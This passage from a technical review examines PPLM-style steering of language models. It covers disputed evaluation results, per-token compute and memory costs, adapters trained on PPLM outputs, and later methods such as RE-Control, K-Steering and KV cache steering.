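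Yang and Klein also counted related words, which the PPLM paper had shown only through samples. For each word on a topic list, they found the nearest neighbour in GloVe, a standard table of word vectors, and left out near-duplicates such as plurals. They counted how many different words from this second list appeared in each passage. PPLM more than doubled this number without optimizing for the words directly. A version of weighted decoding that raised the logits of the words on the original list reduced the number to 0.14 per passage, and its passages often did little more than repeat that list. These results are good evidence that changing the cache moves a text as a whole toward a topic, as Dathathri and colleagues had argued.

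Yang and Klein tested whether PPLM could complete a rhyming couplet. They took 154 first lines from the closing couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets and asked for a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. Neither PPLM nor unsteered GPT-2 produced any correct lines. PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, even with an extra layer where they needed more inputs. Yang and Klein suggest that GPT-2's last hidden layer doesn't hold this information in an accessible form. If so, changing the step size wouldn't help, because the gradient would still come from a classifier that can't recognise the attribute.

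In the book experiment, PPLM made the tone more positive or more negative as requested, and the text remained book-like. Although the classifier was trained on film reviews, annotators thought only 3% of the positive passages and 2% of the negative ones resembled film reviews, compared with 3% for unsteered GPT-2 XL. Each opening was at least 150 characters long, which probably helped keep the text book-like.

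*DExperts* reports much worse results for PPLM. The toxicity test used 1,000 non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman and colleagues, 2020), a set of 100,000 prompts for measuring how readily a model produces toxic text. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and an automatic scorer checked whether any of them was toxic. PPLM left the chance of at least one toxic continuation almost unchanged, at about 52%. If all prompts behaved alike, that would mean about 3% of individual continuations were toxic. Halving that rate would have lowered the 52% to about 31%, so the test was sensitive enough to detect a moderate improvement.

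This agrees with the small change that Dathathri and colleagues found on their three ordinary openings. Most of the evidence that PPLM reduces toxicity comes from prompts that provoke toxic text, and there is little sign that it helps on the harmless prompts that make up most ordinary use.

*DExperts* attributes the very high perplexities on sentiment to occasional passages with extreme values, which suggests that PPLM sometimes broke down. A few such passages can greatly raise the average. If 95 passages out of 100 had a perplexity of 30 and the other five had 2,270, the mean would be 142. The typical PPLM passage may therefore have been much more readable than the mean suggests, although occasionally producing gibberish is still a fault.

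The same experiment included prompts that strongly favoured the opposite sentiment. On prompts where all 25 unsteered continuations had been negative, 8.7% of PPLM's continuations were positive. Even this small effect may be overstated, because the experimenters chose those prompts for having no positive continuations, and a fresh unsteered set would probably have contained a few.

In later work, Chai and colleagues also report that PPLM's output tended to be repetitive when they steered BART. They countered this with a *repetition penalty* of 2, which lowers the logit of every word already in the text. Krause and colleagues used a milder penalty of 1.2 for all their models. In the headline task with BART, PPLM also lowered ROUGE-1, which measures the share of single words that match human-written versions, from 32.6 to 29.5. Some of that loss may come from the simpler decoding method that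 PPLM had to use.

### Why the same baseline scores so differently

The step size is the first thing to check in any later comparison, because good values differ by about a factor of five between versions of the code. Dathathri and colleagues therefore ask in the README that researchers who use PPLM as a baseline either use the original model and classifier or retune the settings.

Krause and colleagues tuned their PPLM baseline on GPT-2 XL, starting from the repository's defaults and trying step sizes of 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.25 and 0.35. A step size of 0.25 gave the best balance of sentiment and quality. The README's sample command for sentiment uses 0.04, so anyone who copied it would have tested PPLM at less than a sixth of the step size that worked best on that model. They also asked the PPLM team for advice and, after getting weaker results with their own classifier data, switched to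 the data that team had used. Their PPLM baseline is probably one of the fairer ones, and it showed clear control toward both positive and negative sentiment.

In *DExperts*, PPLM had almost no control over toxicity and a modest loss of fluency, which might mean the step was too small. But a small step shouldn't raise perplexity fivefold, as happened in the sentiment experiments. Too large a step could explain both the high perplexity and the weak control there, since a classifier will detect little sentiment in broken text. Testing several step sizes on the same prompts would show whether PPLM could have done better or whether it works poorly with GPT-2 Large.

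Several other differences separate these tests from the original:

- *DExperts* generated at most 20 tokens. PPLM's changes to the cache build up over a passage, so short texts give it less time to take effect.
- Krause and colleagues and Chai and colleagues always took the most likely token, while the PPLM paper sampled from the top ten. *DExperts* sampled from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%, which can admit far more than ten.
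- The original sentiment and topic results include reranked variants, and a later paper that runs PPLM without reranking should be compared with BC. For sentiment, the difference between BC and BCR is 34 points.
- PPLM is slow, so experimenters often test it on fewer prompts. *DExperts* used a tenth of the prompts that it used for other methods. That makes the scores less precise, but random selection shouldn't bias them.

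Low scores in these papers are therefore evidence about only one configuration of PPLM. The PPLM paper's own comparisons need the same caution, because its team tuned PPLM and gave it ten attempts per sentiment passage but gave the rival methods only one.

### A checklist for a PPLM result

A reader can judge most reported results, favourable or not, with a few checks:

1. Count the attempts behind each passage. If PPLM chose from ten candidates, the other methods should choose from ten with the same scorer, or every method should get one. Unsteered text with reranking belongs in the comparison too, because it may be enough when the attribute is already common.
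2. Find out who or what judged the attribute. The classifier that steers the text, or chooses among samples, shouldn't also grade it, since PPLM may have learned nothing except how to satisfy that classifier. Human judgments or a classifier trained on different data are better. The score for unsteered text shows where the scale begins, which for a two-label sentiment classifier is near 50%.
3. Look for a measure of fluency that would detect the likely failures. Human ratings caught a loss that perplexity missed in the original sentiment test. If perplexity is the only measure available, the median and the worst cases say more than the mean alone, and a count of repeated words helps too.
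4. Check that the settings would let someone else repeat the run. They include the base model, the code version, the step size, the number of updates, the two fluency safeguards, the decoding method and any repetition penalty. The range of step sizes that the experimenters tried matters as much as the one they chose, and they should have chosen it on openings that they didn't use for the final test.
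5. Read the results for each attribute and kind of prompt separately, with the number of passages beside each percentage. PPLM's averages have combined positive text with negative text, and a large effect on adversarial triggers says little about ordinary prompts.

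## The cost of each token, and training small modules to avoid it

PPLM needs little or no training, but generating text with it takes a lot of computation. Ordinary decoding runs the language model once per token, while PPLM runs it forward and backward several times. PPLM also repeats this work for each passage, even if it has already steered a thousand passages toward the same attribute.

### Counting the passes

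One unit of compute here is one *forward pass* of the frozen model for one new token, which is all plain decoding needs. A *backward pass*, which computes the gradient, takes about two units by the usual rule of thumb.

With a bag of words, each update takes a forward pass to get the next-token probabilities and a backward pass to get the gradient, 3 units in total. A classifier update takes 6 units, because PPLM also runs the averaged embedding through the model and then backpropagates through both forward passes. Each token also needs an unsteered pass for comparison and a final pass with the changed cache.

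| | Bag of words | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one update | 3 | 6 |
| Updates per token (published settings) | 3 | 10 |
| All updates | 9 | 60 |
| Unsteered pass and final pass | 2 | 2 |
| Total per token | 11 | 62 |

These totals are calculated, not measured. The code supports the larger figure for a classifier update. In *fix the loss backward issue*, a revision of the PPLM program hosted on GitLink, the program calls the model again with embeddings as input to get the expected hidden states. Uber's program defaults to three updates per token and a horizon of one token, so a classifier run with these settings would use 20 units per token. Looking one token further ahead adds another forward and backward pass to each update, which would raise the total for ten classifier updates from 62 units to 92.

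The count is too low for the unsteered pass, because the program reruns the model on the whole text so far. At the fiftieth token, this pass does about fifty units of arithmetic instead of one. Averaged over a 50-token passage, the totals become about 36 and 87. Running time increases less than this, because a graphics processor (GPU) can handle those fifty tokens in parallel. Keeping a second, unsteered cache would avoid the extra work.

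The count may also be too high because it uses the rule of thumb for backward passes. A normal backward pass does two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of a layer's input and one for the gradient of its weights. PPLM never changes the weights, so it needs only the input gradient. If the program skips the weight gradients, a backward pass takes about one unit, and the totals fall to 8 and 42.

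### Why another estimate is only 4

In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) calculate that PPLM takes 4 times as much computation as plain decoding. They count two forward passes and one backward pass per token, which is correct for a single update with no separate unsteered pass. They also leave out the second forward pass that a classifier needs, although the appendix with this calculation describes PPLM as using a classifier. With all of these passes included, a single classifier update would take 8 times as much computation as plain decoding, and the published setting uses ten updates.

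Their comparison is still useful because it shows the effect of using a larger language model. Their method, RAD, uses a small reward model to score the 20 most likely next tokens and raises the probability of those with high scores. GeDi, by Krause and colleagues, and DExperts also use separate models for guidance. The table gives the computation per token relative to plain decoding, first for GPT-2 Large and then for LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with about 80 times as many parameters. The second row uses the count above, and the other rows are Deng and Raffel's estimates.

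| Method | GPT-2 Large | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM, one update | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| PPLM, ten classifier updates | 62 | 62 |
| GeDi | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | 3.0 | 1.02 |
| RAD | 3.4 | 1.03 |

A separate guide model adds a fixed amount of computation per token, which is negligible when the language model is large. PPLM multiplies the language model's own computation, so its relative overhead stays the same at any size. On LLaMA 65B, generating a token without steering takes about 129 billion arithmetic operations. GeDi would add 1.2 billion, while PPLM at the published sentiment setting would need about 8 trillion in total.

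The figures for GeDi and DExperts on LLaMA are theoretical, because both methods need guide models that share the language model's vocabulary, and the estimate uses GPT-2 guide models, which don't share LLaMA's. Deng and Raffel did run RAD on LLaMA with a GPT-2 reward model. It reduced toxicity, but less than it had on GPT-2 Large, and they suggest that the mismatched vocabularies distorted the scores.

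### Reranking multiplies the cost

The computation described so far is for a single attempt. With reranking, Dathathri and colleagues kept three of every ten topic passages and one of every ten sentiment passages, so each kept passage took about 3.3 attempts for topics and 10 for sentiment. Scoring the candidates adds little computation, since the language model has already produced the hidden states and probabilities that the attribute model needs.

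| Variant | Topics, cost per kept token | Sentiment, cost per kept token |
|---|---|---|
| B (plain) | 1 | 1 |
| BR (reranking) | 3.3 | 10 |
| BC (gradient) | 11 | 62 |
| BCR (both) | 37 | 620 |

One reranked sentiment passage therefore takes as much computation as 620 unsteered passages of the same length. The time doesn't increase quite as much, because a GPU can generate the ten candidates in one batch.

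Reranking a larger batch of plain samples might have matched gradient steering for the same amount of computation. Dathathri and colleagues tested reranking only with batches of ten, but steering one passage toward positive sentiment takes as much computation as generating 62 plain ones. Annotators judged 41.5% of the steered passages to be positive and only 3.7% of the plain ones, but even at 3.7%, a batch of 62 would contain at least one positive passage about 90% of the time. The classifier would still have to find it, and the chance that a bad passage gets the top score grows with the number of candidates. The 3.7% is also a rough estimate from 45 passages.

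For topics, this argument is weaker, because reranking by the word-list score added so little that a larger batch might not help much.

### Memory

During plain decoding, a program can discard a layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has used them, and keep only the keys and values. A backward pass needs those intermediate results, so PPLM must keep them until each update is complete. It also needs several arrays as large as the cache: the unsteered cache, the steered cache H, the perturbation ΔH, the sum H + ΔH, and the gradient.

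For GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the cache holds about 49,000 numbers per token. At four bytes per number, a 100-token passage needs about 20 MB for one array of this size and 100 MB for all five. A batch of ten needs about 1 GB, which fits on an ordinary graphics card alongside the model's 1.4 GB of weights.

Larger models and longer texts need far more memory. LLaMA 65B has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so its cache holds about 1.3 million numbers per token. At two bytes each, five arrays for a 2,000-token text would take about 26 GB per passage, not counting intermediate results. Training the model would need even more, because PPLM doesn't store gradients for the weights. But a service that handles many users at once would need this memory for each one, and software designed for fast generation usually can't run a backward pass.

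### Measured times

Krause and colleagues provide the best timings for checking the count. They generated 256-token sequences with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Plain decoding took 0.060 seconds per token, GeDi took 0.095 and PPLM with ten updates took 3.116. For a whole sequence, that is about 15 seconds, 24 seconds and 13 minutes.

PPLM was thus 52 times slower than plain decoding, which is between the 42 units expected if the backward pass skips the weight gradients and the 62 expected if it doesn't. This also suggests that rerunning the text for the unsteered pass takes little time. If time depended only on the amount of arithmetic, that step would have added more than 120 units per token on average over a 256-token sequence.

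More updates make PPLM slower. In 2022, on a model the size of GPT-2 small, PPLM with 30 updates per token took about 80 minutes to generate 50 samples, or 96 seconds each. FUDGE, which uses a light classifier to score 200 candidate next tokens at each step, took 50 seconds for all 50. FUDGE generated its samples as a batch while PPLM generated them one at a time, so batching explains part of the 96-fold difference. But by the count, 30 classifier updates take 182 units per token, so PPLM would have been slow even with a batch.

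Halving the number of updates per token nearly halves the running time, though each update may then need a larger step to get the same control. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens would reduce the computation for a 50-token sentiment passage from 3,100 units to 1,300, but only if the program then skips the passes that compute the unused gradients, instead of just setting the step size to zero.

Updating a window of recent tokens saves much less computation than stopping early. The gradient still has to be propagated back through every layer to reach the window, so the number of passes stays the same.

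### Training adapters on PPLM's replies

Even with these speedups, PPLM is too slow for conversation. Madotto and colleagues therefore used it only to generate training examples for small modules that could produce the attribute without computing gradients during generation.

They took 100 general conversations and cut them into 1,100 dialogue openings using a moving window of two turns. For 80% of the openings, PPLM steered the chat model DialoGPT to write replies with a given attribute. They then trained *adapters*, small modules that sit on top of each transformer layer, to reproduce those replies while DialoGPT's weights stayed frozen. They trained a separate set of adapters for each of six attributes: positive, negative, question, business, science and technology, and sport.

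If h is the hidden state that comes out of a layer, the adapter replaces it with

h + ReLU(LN(h) · W_E) · W_D

LN rescales the numbers in h to a standard range. The matrix W_E compresses them into a much shorter vector, ReLU sets its negative entries to zero, and W_D expands the result to the original length. Because the adapter adds its output to h, it leaves the model unchanged if W_D is zero. Training adjusts only W_E, W_D and LN's parameters.

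Each set of adapters adds less than 1.5% to the number of parameters, so it should add only about 1.5% to the arithmetic for each token. With 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, that parameter limit restricts the short vector to about 105 numbers. Each attribute still needs up to about 5 million parameters, compared with about a thousand for a PPLM classifier.

Training uses the usual language-modeling objective, which raises the probability of each token in PPLM's reply, given the dialogue and the earlier tokens of the reply. The attribute classifier affects training only through the replies it helped to produce.

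### How the adapters performed

Madotto and colleagues tested the adapters on the remaining 20% of the openings. For every method, they kept the best of ten replies and evaluated it with a separate classifier trained on other examples.

| Measure | PPLM | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Outside classifier, overall | 49.5% | 70.0% |
| Positive | 75.1% | 93.0% |
| Negative | 51.7% | 73.1% |
| Business | 47.3% | 68.7% |
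| Science and technology | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Sport | 59.2% | 83.1% |
| PPLM's own classifiers | 73.3% | 96.5% |
| Perplexity | 45.9 | 41.6 |
| Dist-1 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Dist-2 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Dist-3 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The adapters did better than PPLM on every attribute in the table, and the perplexity of their replies was close to unsteered DialoGPT's 39.6. The overall scores don't match the five individual scores, which average 65.3% for PPLM and 83.4% for the adapters. The paper describes the overall score as an average over six attributes, but even a zero on the sixth would give PPLM an average of 54.4%, not the reported 49.5%. The adapters' gain over PPLM is similar either way, at 20.5 points on the overall scores and 18.1 on the average of the five individual ones.

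Human judges compared the methods in pairs and ranked them in the same order. They preferred the adapters to PPLM for showing the attribute, and PPLM to weighted decoding and unsteered DialoGPT. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between weighted decoding and unsteered DialoGPT. The methods did not differ significantly in how human their replies seemed, even with 210 judgements per comparison. The judges often chose "both" on that question, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

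Splitting the openings at random may have favoured the adapters, because neighbouring windows from the same conversation share a turn. With 80% of the openings used for training, a test opening in the middle of a conversation had a 96% chance of having at least one neighbour in the training set. PPLM did no training on dialogue, so it couldn't benefit from this overlap. Splitting the data by conversation would have shown how well the adapters handle unfamiliar dialogue.

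The adapters took 0.123 seconds per token on one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, and the paper gives 148.5 seconds per token for PPLM. PPLM therefore took about 1,200 times as long, a much higher ratio than expected from the count. Its time per token was also 48 times the figure that Krause and colleagues measured on a model more than four times as large. Generating the ten candidates one after another could explain part of the excess. With 20 updates per token, ten candidates would take about 1,220 units.

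The 148.5 seconds may instead be the time for a whole reply. Writing 880 training replies of 20 tokens each would take one card about 30 days per attribute at 148.5 seconds per token, but about 36 hours at 148.5 seconds per reply. The adapters are certainly much faster than PPLM, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

PPLM's slowness matters less when it only has to write training data. If each training opening supplied one reply, most of the computation went into generating 880 PPLM replies per attribute. An adapter would then save computation overall once it had generated roughly 900 replies. A chat service could generate that many in minutes, but someone who wants a few dozen passages about space would do better to use PPLM directly.

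### Why the adapters could outperform PPLM

The adapters trained to imitate PPLM did better than PPLM itself, and the selection of their training replies is a likely reason. If Madotto and colleagues chose those replies in the same way as the test replies, the adapters learned from the best of ten attempts.

Suppose 20% of single PPLM replies have the attribute, and choosing the best of ten raises that to 60%. An adapter that learned to imitate the chosen replies would have the attribute in about 60% of its single replies. Choosing the best of ten adapter replies would then raise the rate again. The adapters therefore benefit from selection in both training and testing, while PPLM benefits only in testing.

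Training a small module also averages over many PPLM replies. PPLM solves a new optimization problem at every token, and a step that works in one dialogue can be too weak or too strong in another. The resulting mistakes vary from reply to reply, but most replies show the attribute. A small module has limited capacity to memorise individual mistakes, so it should mainly learn what the replies have in common.

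The adapters also learn from complete replies, whereas PPLM evaluates only one token ahead and can miss an opening that would lead to the attribute several words later. If such openings are common among the selected replies, training makes the adapters more likely to produce them. Madotto and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations separately. Training one set of adapters on randomly chosen PPLM replies and another on the best of ten would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

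Part of the gain may come from repetitive vocabulary. The adapters' Dist-1 was 0.17, lower than PPLM's 0.24 and unsteered DialoGPT's 0.22. When Madotto and colleagues read 200 adapter replies, they repeatedly found "horrible", "terrible" and "worst" in the negative ones, and "beautiful", "happy" and "wonderful" in the positive ones. A sentiment classifier recognises such words easily. Stock phrases are also easy to predict, so they may account for some of the improvement in perplexity.

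One of their examples shows the difference. In a conversation about Christmas decorations, one speaker has put up colourful LED lights. Steered toward negative sentiment, PPLM replied that it wasn't a fan of LEDs because "They always seem to fail". The adapter's reply called the decorating "the absolute most boring thing". Both replies are negative, but only PPLM's is about the lights, and the adapter's would fit almost any hobby. The outside classifier doesn't measure how well a reply fits the conversation, and the human judges might not have considered it either when asked which reply showed the attribute more clearly.

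Madotto and colleagues also found that the adapters worked best in open-ended dialogue. When the conversation left less freedom, a reply could seem sudden or out of context.

### What the adapters give up

Adapters lose much of the flexibility that was the reason for using PPLM. A user can add a topic to PPLM by writing a list of words, but adding one to the adapter system requires a working PPLM setup for that topic, several hundred generated replies and a training run.

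The strength of the steering also becomes harder to adjust. PPLM users can change the step size for each passage, while the adapters learn the strength used to generate their training data. Multiplying an adapter's output by a number between 0 and 1 might weaken the steering, but Madotto and colleagues tested only the full adapters.

Combining attributes is also harder with adapters. PPLM can add the gradients for different attributes, but adapters for sport and negative sentiment are trained separately, so using them together might not produce negative replies about sport. It would be safer to have PPLM write replies with both attributes and train a new set of adapters on them. Six attributes make fifteen possible pairs, although some, such as positive and negative, make no sense.

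### Learning from the gradients instead of the text

The adapters learn only from the text that PPLM generated, not from the changes to the model's activations that produced it. *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller* (2024) describes SelfControl, a method that trains a small module on gradients instead.

SelfControl also replaces the attribute classifier with the language model's evaluation of its own text. It works in a loop:

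1. The model generates a reply in the ordinary way.
2. The program appends a *suffix*, a string that expresses the wanted behaviour, and chooses a target label. For "Be Happier", one of the paper's examples, the suffix might ask whether the reply sounds happy, with "yes" as the target.
3. The program computes a score for the suffix and the gradient of that score with respect to the model's hidden states.
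4. It adds the gradients to the hidden states, and the model generates a new reply from them. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

Users can combine suffixes to ask for several behaviours. Suffixes don't need labelled examples, so a new attribute takes about as much preparation as a PPLM word list. But a suffix can express attributes that a word list can't, provided the model can recognise them in its own text.

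SelfControl avoids PPLM's one-token horizon because it scores a complete reply. It should also need less computation per token. Scoring the reply and computing the gradient takes about 3 units per token, and generating a new reply takes 1. A first reply followed by five rounds would therefore take about 21 units per token, compared with 62 for PPLM's sentiment setting. This estimate assumes one new reply per round and a suffix much shorter than the reply. SelfControl can also process a whole reply in one forward and one backward pass, which a GPU does much faster than separate passes for every token.

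The tokens of the sampled reply are fixed, so SelfControl's gradient shows how to make the model rate those same words more highly. A change to the hidden states could raise that rating without making the next reply happier. PPLM's program avoids this weakness by holding the hidden states of existing tokens constant. SelfControl can detect the problem by scoring each new reply, but the score comes from the model being steered. If the model rates sarcasm as happiness, further rounds could make the reply more sarcastic. A separate classifier or human judges would have to check the results.

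The loop still needs backward passes for every new input. A second version of the method avoids this by compressing the gradients from many inputs into a trained module called a PrefixController. The module steers the model on inputs it wasn't trained on, and it can control several behaviours at once. As with the adapters, the gradient computation happens during training, so generation needs no backward pass and should take little more compute than plain decoding.

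Gradients could be a richer source of training data than finished replies. A 20-token reply gives an adapter 20 correct answers to learn from, each partly the result of random sampling. The gradients for the same reply contain thousands of numbers per token and show which internal changes would raise the score. But gradients are specific to one model. Replies written with PPLM could train adapters for a different chat model, whereas a PrefixController would need new gradients if its language model changed.

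## Later methods with cheaper or steadier interventions

Adapters avoid PPLM's extra computation during generation by computing gradients during training instead. Since 2024, researchers have also changed the intervention itself. RE-Control and K-Steering take gradients from a small network that reads the model's hidden states. KV cache steering edits the cache once, with fixed vectors and no gradient. MISVO adds vectors just before the output layer and limits them with a penalty that approximates the KL divergence.

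These methods run on instruction-tuned models, with up to 70 billion parameters in one case. But the papers on K-Steering, KV cache steering and MISVO don't include PPLM as a baseline, so a comparison with PPLM has to be based on how the methods work and how much computation they use.

### Stopping the gradient at the hidden state

PPLM is slow mainly because each gradient has to pass back through the whole language model to reach the cache. If a method edits the hidden state that the classifier reads, the gradient only has to pass through the classifier.

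With this shortcut, PPLM's one-layer classifier is unsuitable for most purposes. The gradient of a linear classifier's logit is its row of weights, which is the same for every input. Following it adds a fixed *steering vector* to the hidden state, which could be done without computing a gradient. The classifier needs at least one non-linear layer for the edit to depend on the text.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, introduced RE-Control, which edits the last hidden state before the output layer. Call that state zₜ, the edit uₜ, and the output layer's weights and biases W and b. The next token then comes from

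softmax(W(zₜ + uₜ) + b)

RE-Control chooses uₜ by gradient ascent on a *value function* V, a small network that predicts from a hidden state how much reward the finished response will get. The reward could be a score for helpfulness, for example. Kong and colleagues train V with the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an unfinished text is the average value after the next token:

V(text so far) = Σ_w p(w | text so far) · V(text so far, w)

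At the end of the response, V should equal the reward itself.

The earlier example of "The food was" shows how a value function could help with PPLM's short horizon. A classifier reading only the fragment gave 0.05 after "not" and 0.95 after "great". A well-trained value function would give 0.3 and 0.9, the true shares of positive continuations. If the model chose "not" two-thirds of the time and "great" otherwise, the value before that choice would be 0.5. The value function therefore estimates the factor that Bayes' rule requires, which PPLM's classifier does not.

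However, V learns which hidden states predict a high reward, and editing a state affects the response only through the next token. Suppose V has learned that one feature of the hidden state marks an easy question, which usually gets a good answer. Strengthening that feature raises V without making the question easier, and it may not change the output layer's token probabilities. The gradient of V doesn't distinguish such edits from useful ones.

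RE-Control's edits also don't enter the cache, because the model computes each layer's keys and values before it reaches the final hidden state. The edits affect later tokens only by changing which tokens the model chooses. This avoids the buildup of edits that causes problems in PPLM, but RE-Control has to steer again at every token.

### What RE-Control costs

*Pref-CTRL* (2026) extends RE-Control and reports the dimensions of the value function that both methods use. For a language model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the value function has two layers of 4,096 units and a single output, or about 34 million parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, one forward and one backward pass through the value function take about 1% as much computation as one pass through the language model. A hundred updates would roughly double the computation per token, whereas a single classifier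 update in PPLM adds about six times the computation of plain decoding.

Training, which comes earlier, requires a lot of data and storage. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) notes that Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts from SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, to collect hidden states, responses and rewards. Storing the states for one 100-token response per prompt, at two bytes per number, would take about 286 GB. Each new reward also requires new scores and a newly trained value function.

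Kong and colleagues report that RE-Control outperforms existing test-time alignment methods and needs far fewer resources than fine-tuning. The later *Pref-CTRL* reports higher rewards and win rates than RE-Control on two preference datasets. It adds two terms to the loss used to train the value function V. One makes V score preferred responses above rejected ones, and the other keeps the scores of generated and preferred responses close together, to discourage over-optimisation. Both methods make the same kind of edit during generation, so the improvement suggests that the original value function was a weak point.

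The parallel between RE-Control and PPLM is based on their update rules, not on a claim by Kong and colleagues. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) discusses both methods but classifies PPLM as controlled text generation and RE-Control as representation editing. Its own method, SEA, is closer to the image work that inspired PPLM. SEA samples in a continuous space using reward-guided Langevin steps, and it needs neither a separate value function nor edits at each token.

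### One classifier for several attributes

*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, which aims to steer a model toward several attributes at once without the attributes interfering with each other. The paper cites PPLM as an example of gradient-guided control with a small classifier, but names a 2024 study of jailbreaks as its main technical precursor.

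The classifier has two hidden layers of 256 units and one output per attribute, or about a million parameters for a 7-billion-parameter model. It reads the *residual stream*, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its result. If a is that vector at the chosen layer, K-Steering minimises

L = −(mean logit of the wanted attributes) + (mean logit of the unwanted ones)

by repeating the update

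a ← a − αₖ ∂L/∂a

The step size αₖ can shrink with each repetition. The edited vector then passes through the remaining layers, so K-Steering, unlike RE-Control, can affect the keys and values in those layers that later tokens attend to.

Because K-Steering averages the logits of the wanted attributes, it can strengthen one attribute at the expense of another. For example, a step that raises one logit by 3 and lowers the other by 1 still raises the average. PPLM partly avoids this problem by summing log-probabilities. Once a classifier is confident that the first attribute is present, raising that logit further barely changes its log-probability, so the gradient shifts toward the second attribute.

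### K-Steering's results

Oozeer and colleagues built two test sets with GPT-4o-Mini. ToneBank has questions that a model can answer in six conversational tones, and DebateMix has questions that suit ten debating styles. They compared K-Steering with two methods that add fixed vectors. *Contrastive activation addition* (CAA) subtracts the average activation without an attribute from the average activation with it. *Deep causal transcoding* (DCT) learns 256 vectors, and the experimenters pick those that best match each attribute. Both methods average the vectors to steer toward several attributes.

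The comparison chose step sizes more carefully than most tests of PPLM. For each method and combination of attributes, it used binary search to find the largest step at which GPT-4o-Mini still judged the output coherent. It then measured how much the probability of the wanted attributes rose, using a classifier on the model's final layer trained on separate examples. The table shows the results for OLMo-2 7B.

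| Attributes at once | Test set | CAA | DCT | K-Steering | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ToneBank | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 2 | ToneBank | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 3 | ToneBank | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1 | DebateMix | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 2 | DebateMix | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | DebateMix | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The calculation in the last column assumes that the score is the average probability of the wanted attributes. The classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so three wanted tones can average at most 1/3. Without steering, the average over all combinations of six tones is 1/6, so steering can raise it by at most 0.17. K-Steering's control on ToneBank therefore falls from 0.37 with one tone to 0.09 with three mostly because the maximum possible rise is smaller. As a share of that maximum, its control was 44% with one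 tone, 63% with two and 54% with three.

Oozeer and colleagues write that K-Steering beats both baselines on every model and number of attributes, apart from one tie. However, their figures show CAA beating K-Steering by 0.12 to 0.09 for two tones on Mistral 7B.

The evidence from finished text is weaker. For each model, test set and number of attributes, the experimenters took the combinations on which the classifier's scores for K-Steering and CAA differed most, and asked a language model to judge which outputs showed the attributes more clearly. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 of 15 cases. Random guessing would match at least that many about 15% of the time, and several of the judge's margins were only 0.01.

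K-Steering lost its advantage over CAA when both methods steered at every layer instead of one. On six pairs of debating styles, K-Steering's average score was 0.75 and CAA's was 0.78, and Oozeer and colleagues say there was no clear winner. A fixed vector like CAA's may be enough when it acts at every layer.

As in PPLM, taking more gradient steps helped when each step was small, but with large steps the output soon became incoherent. The best step size varied greatly by layer, from 0.7 at layer 4 to 25 at layer 27, so knowing what works at one layer doesn't help in choosing a step size for another. Each step needs only a pass through the tiny classifier, but searching for good combinations of step size and step count took so much computation that Oozeer and colleagues tested only a few.

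K-Steering can also remove an attribute in a single step, by reversing the part of a that lies along the gradient v of the unwanted logit:

a ← a − 2 · (a·v / v·v) · v

If a is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (−3, 4). This needs no step size, but if a were already (−3, 4), the same formula would give (3, 4) and strengthen the unwanted attribute. On the debating styles, this version of K-Steering did better than the corresponding fixed-vector method in six of ten cases. On conversational tones it never did better, and for the "expert" tone it scored 0.43 against the fixed-vector method's 0.70.

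### Changing the cache once, without a gradient

KV cache steering edits the same keys and values as PPLM but computes no gradients. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as an extension of activation steering and doesn't cite PPLM. The paper uses it mainly to make small models reason step by step.

The method needs pairs of prompts. In each pair, both prompts contain worked examples followed by the same question, but only the examples in the positive prompt include reasoning steps, which GPT-4o wrote. The program runs both prompts through the model, takes the keys and values of the last token, and averages the differences over N pairs. For each layer,

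Sᵏ = (1/N) Σ (k⁺ − k⁻)

Sᵛ = (1/N) Σ (v⁺ − v⁻)

where k⁺ and v⁺ come from the positive prompt and k⁻ and v⁻ from the negative one. If two pairs gave value differences of (1, 0) and (3, 0), Sᵛ would be (2, 0). Averaging should cancel what is particular to each question and keep what the positive prompts have in common.

To steer a new prompt, the program first processes it as usual. It then changes the cache at the last prompt token, in every layer:

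K ← K + cᵏSᵏ

V ← V + cᵛSᵛ

Generation then continues normally. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, the best coefficients were about 0.3 for keys and 6 for values. Keys probably need the smaller coefficient because they enter the softmax that sets the attention weights, so a small change to them can shift attention a lot.

### Whether edits to a fixed cache compound

Ordinary activation steering adds a vector to a hidden state at each new token. The change passes through all the higher layers and alters the keys and values the model stores there. When the model processes the next token, it attends to those altered keys and values and adds the vector again. Belitsky and colleagues argue that these small changes can build up until they damage the text.

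A past token's cache entries aren't recomputed, so changing its keys at layer 5 doesn't change its stored keys at layer 6. The program can therefore edit every layer without one edit affecting the next.

The argument holds for the edited token but not for the tokens that follow. A new token attends to the edited cache at layer 5, which changes its input to layer 6, where it attends to another edited entry. The model then caches that token's own keys and values, which reflect both edits. The influence can therefore spread and reinforce itself, even though the program never adds the vector again.

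PPLM also edits the cache, and its edits accumulate from token to token, so the stability of cache steering must come mainly from making only one edit, at one position.

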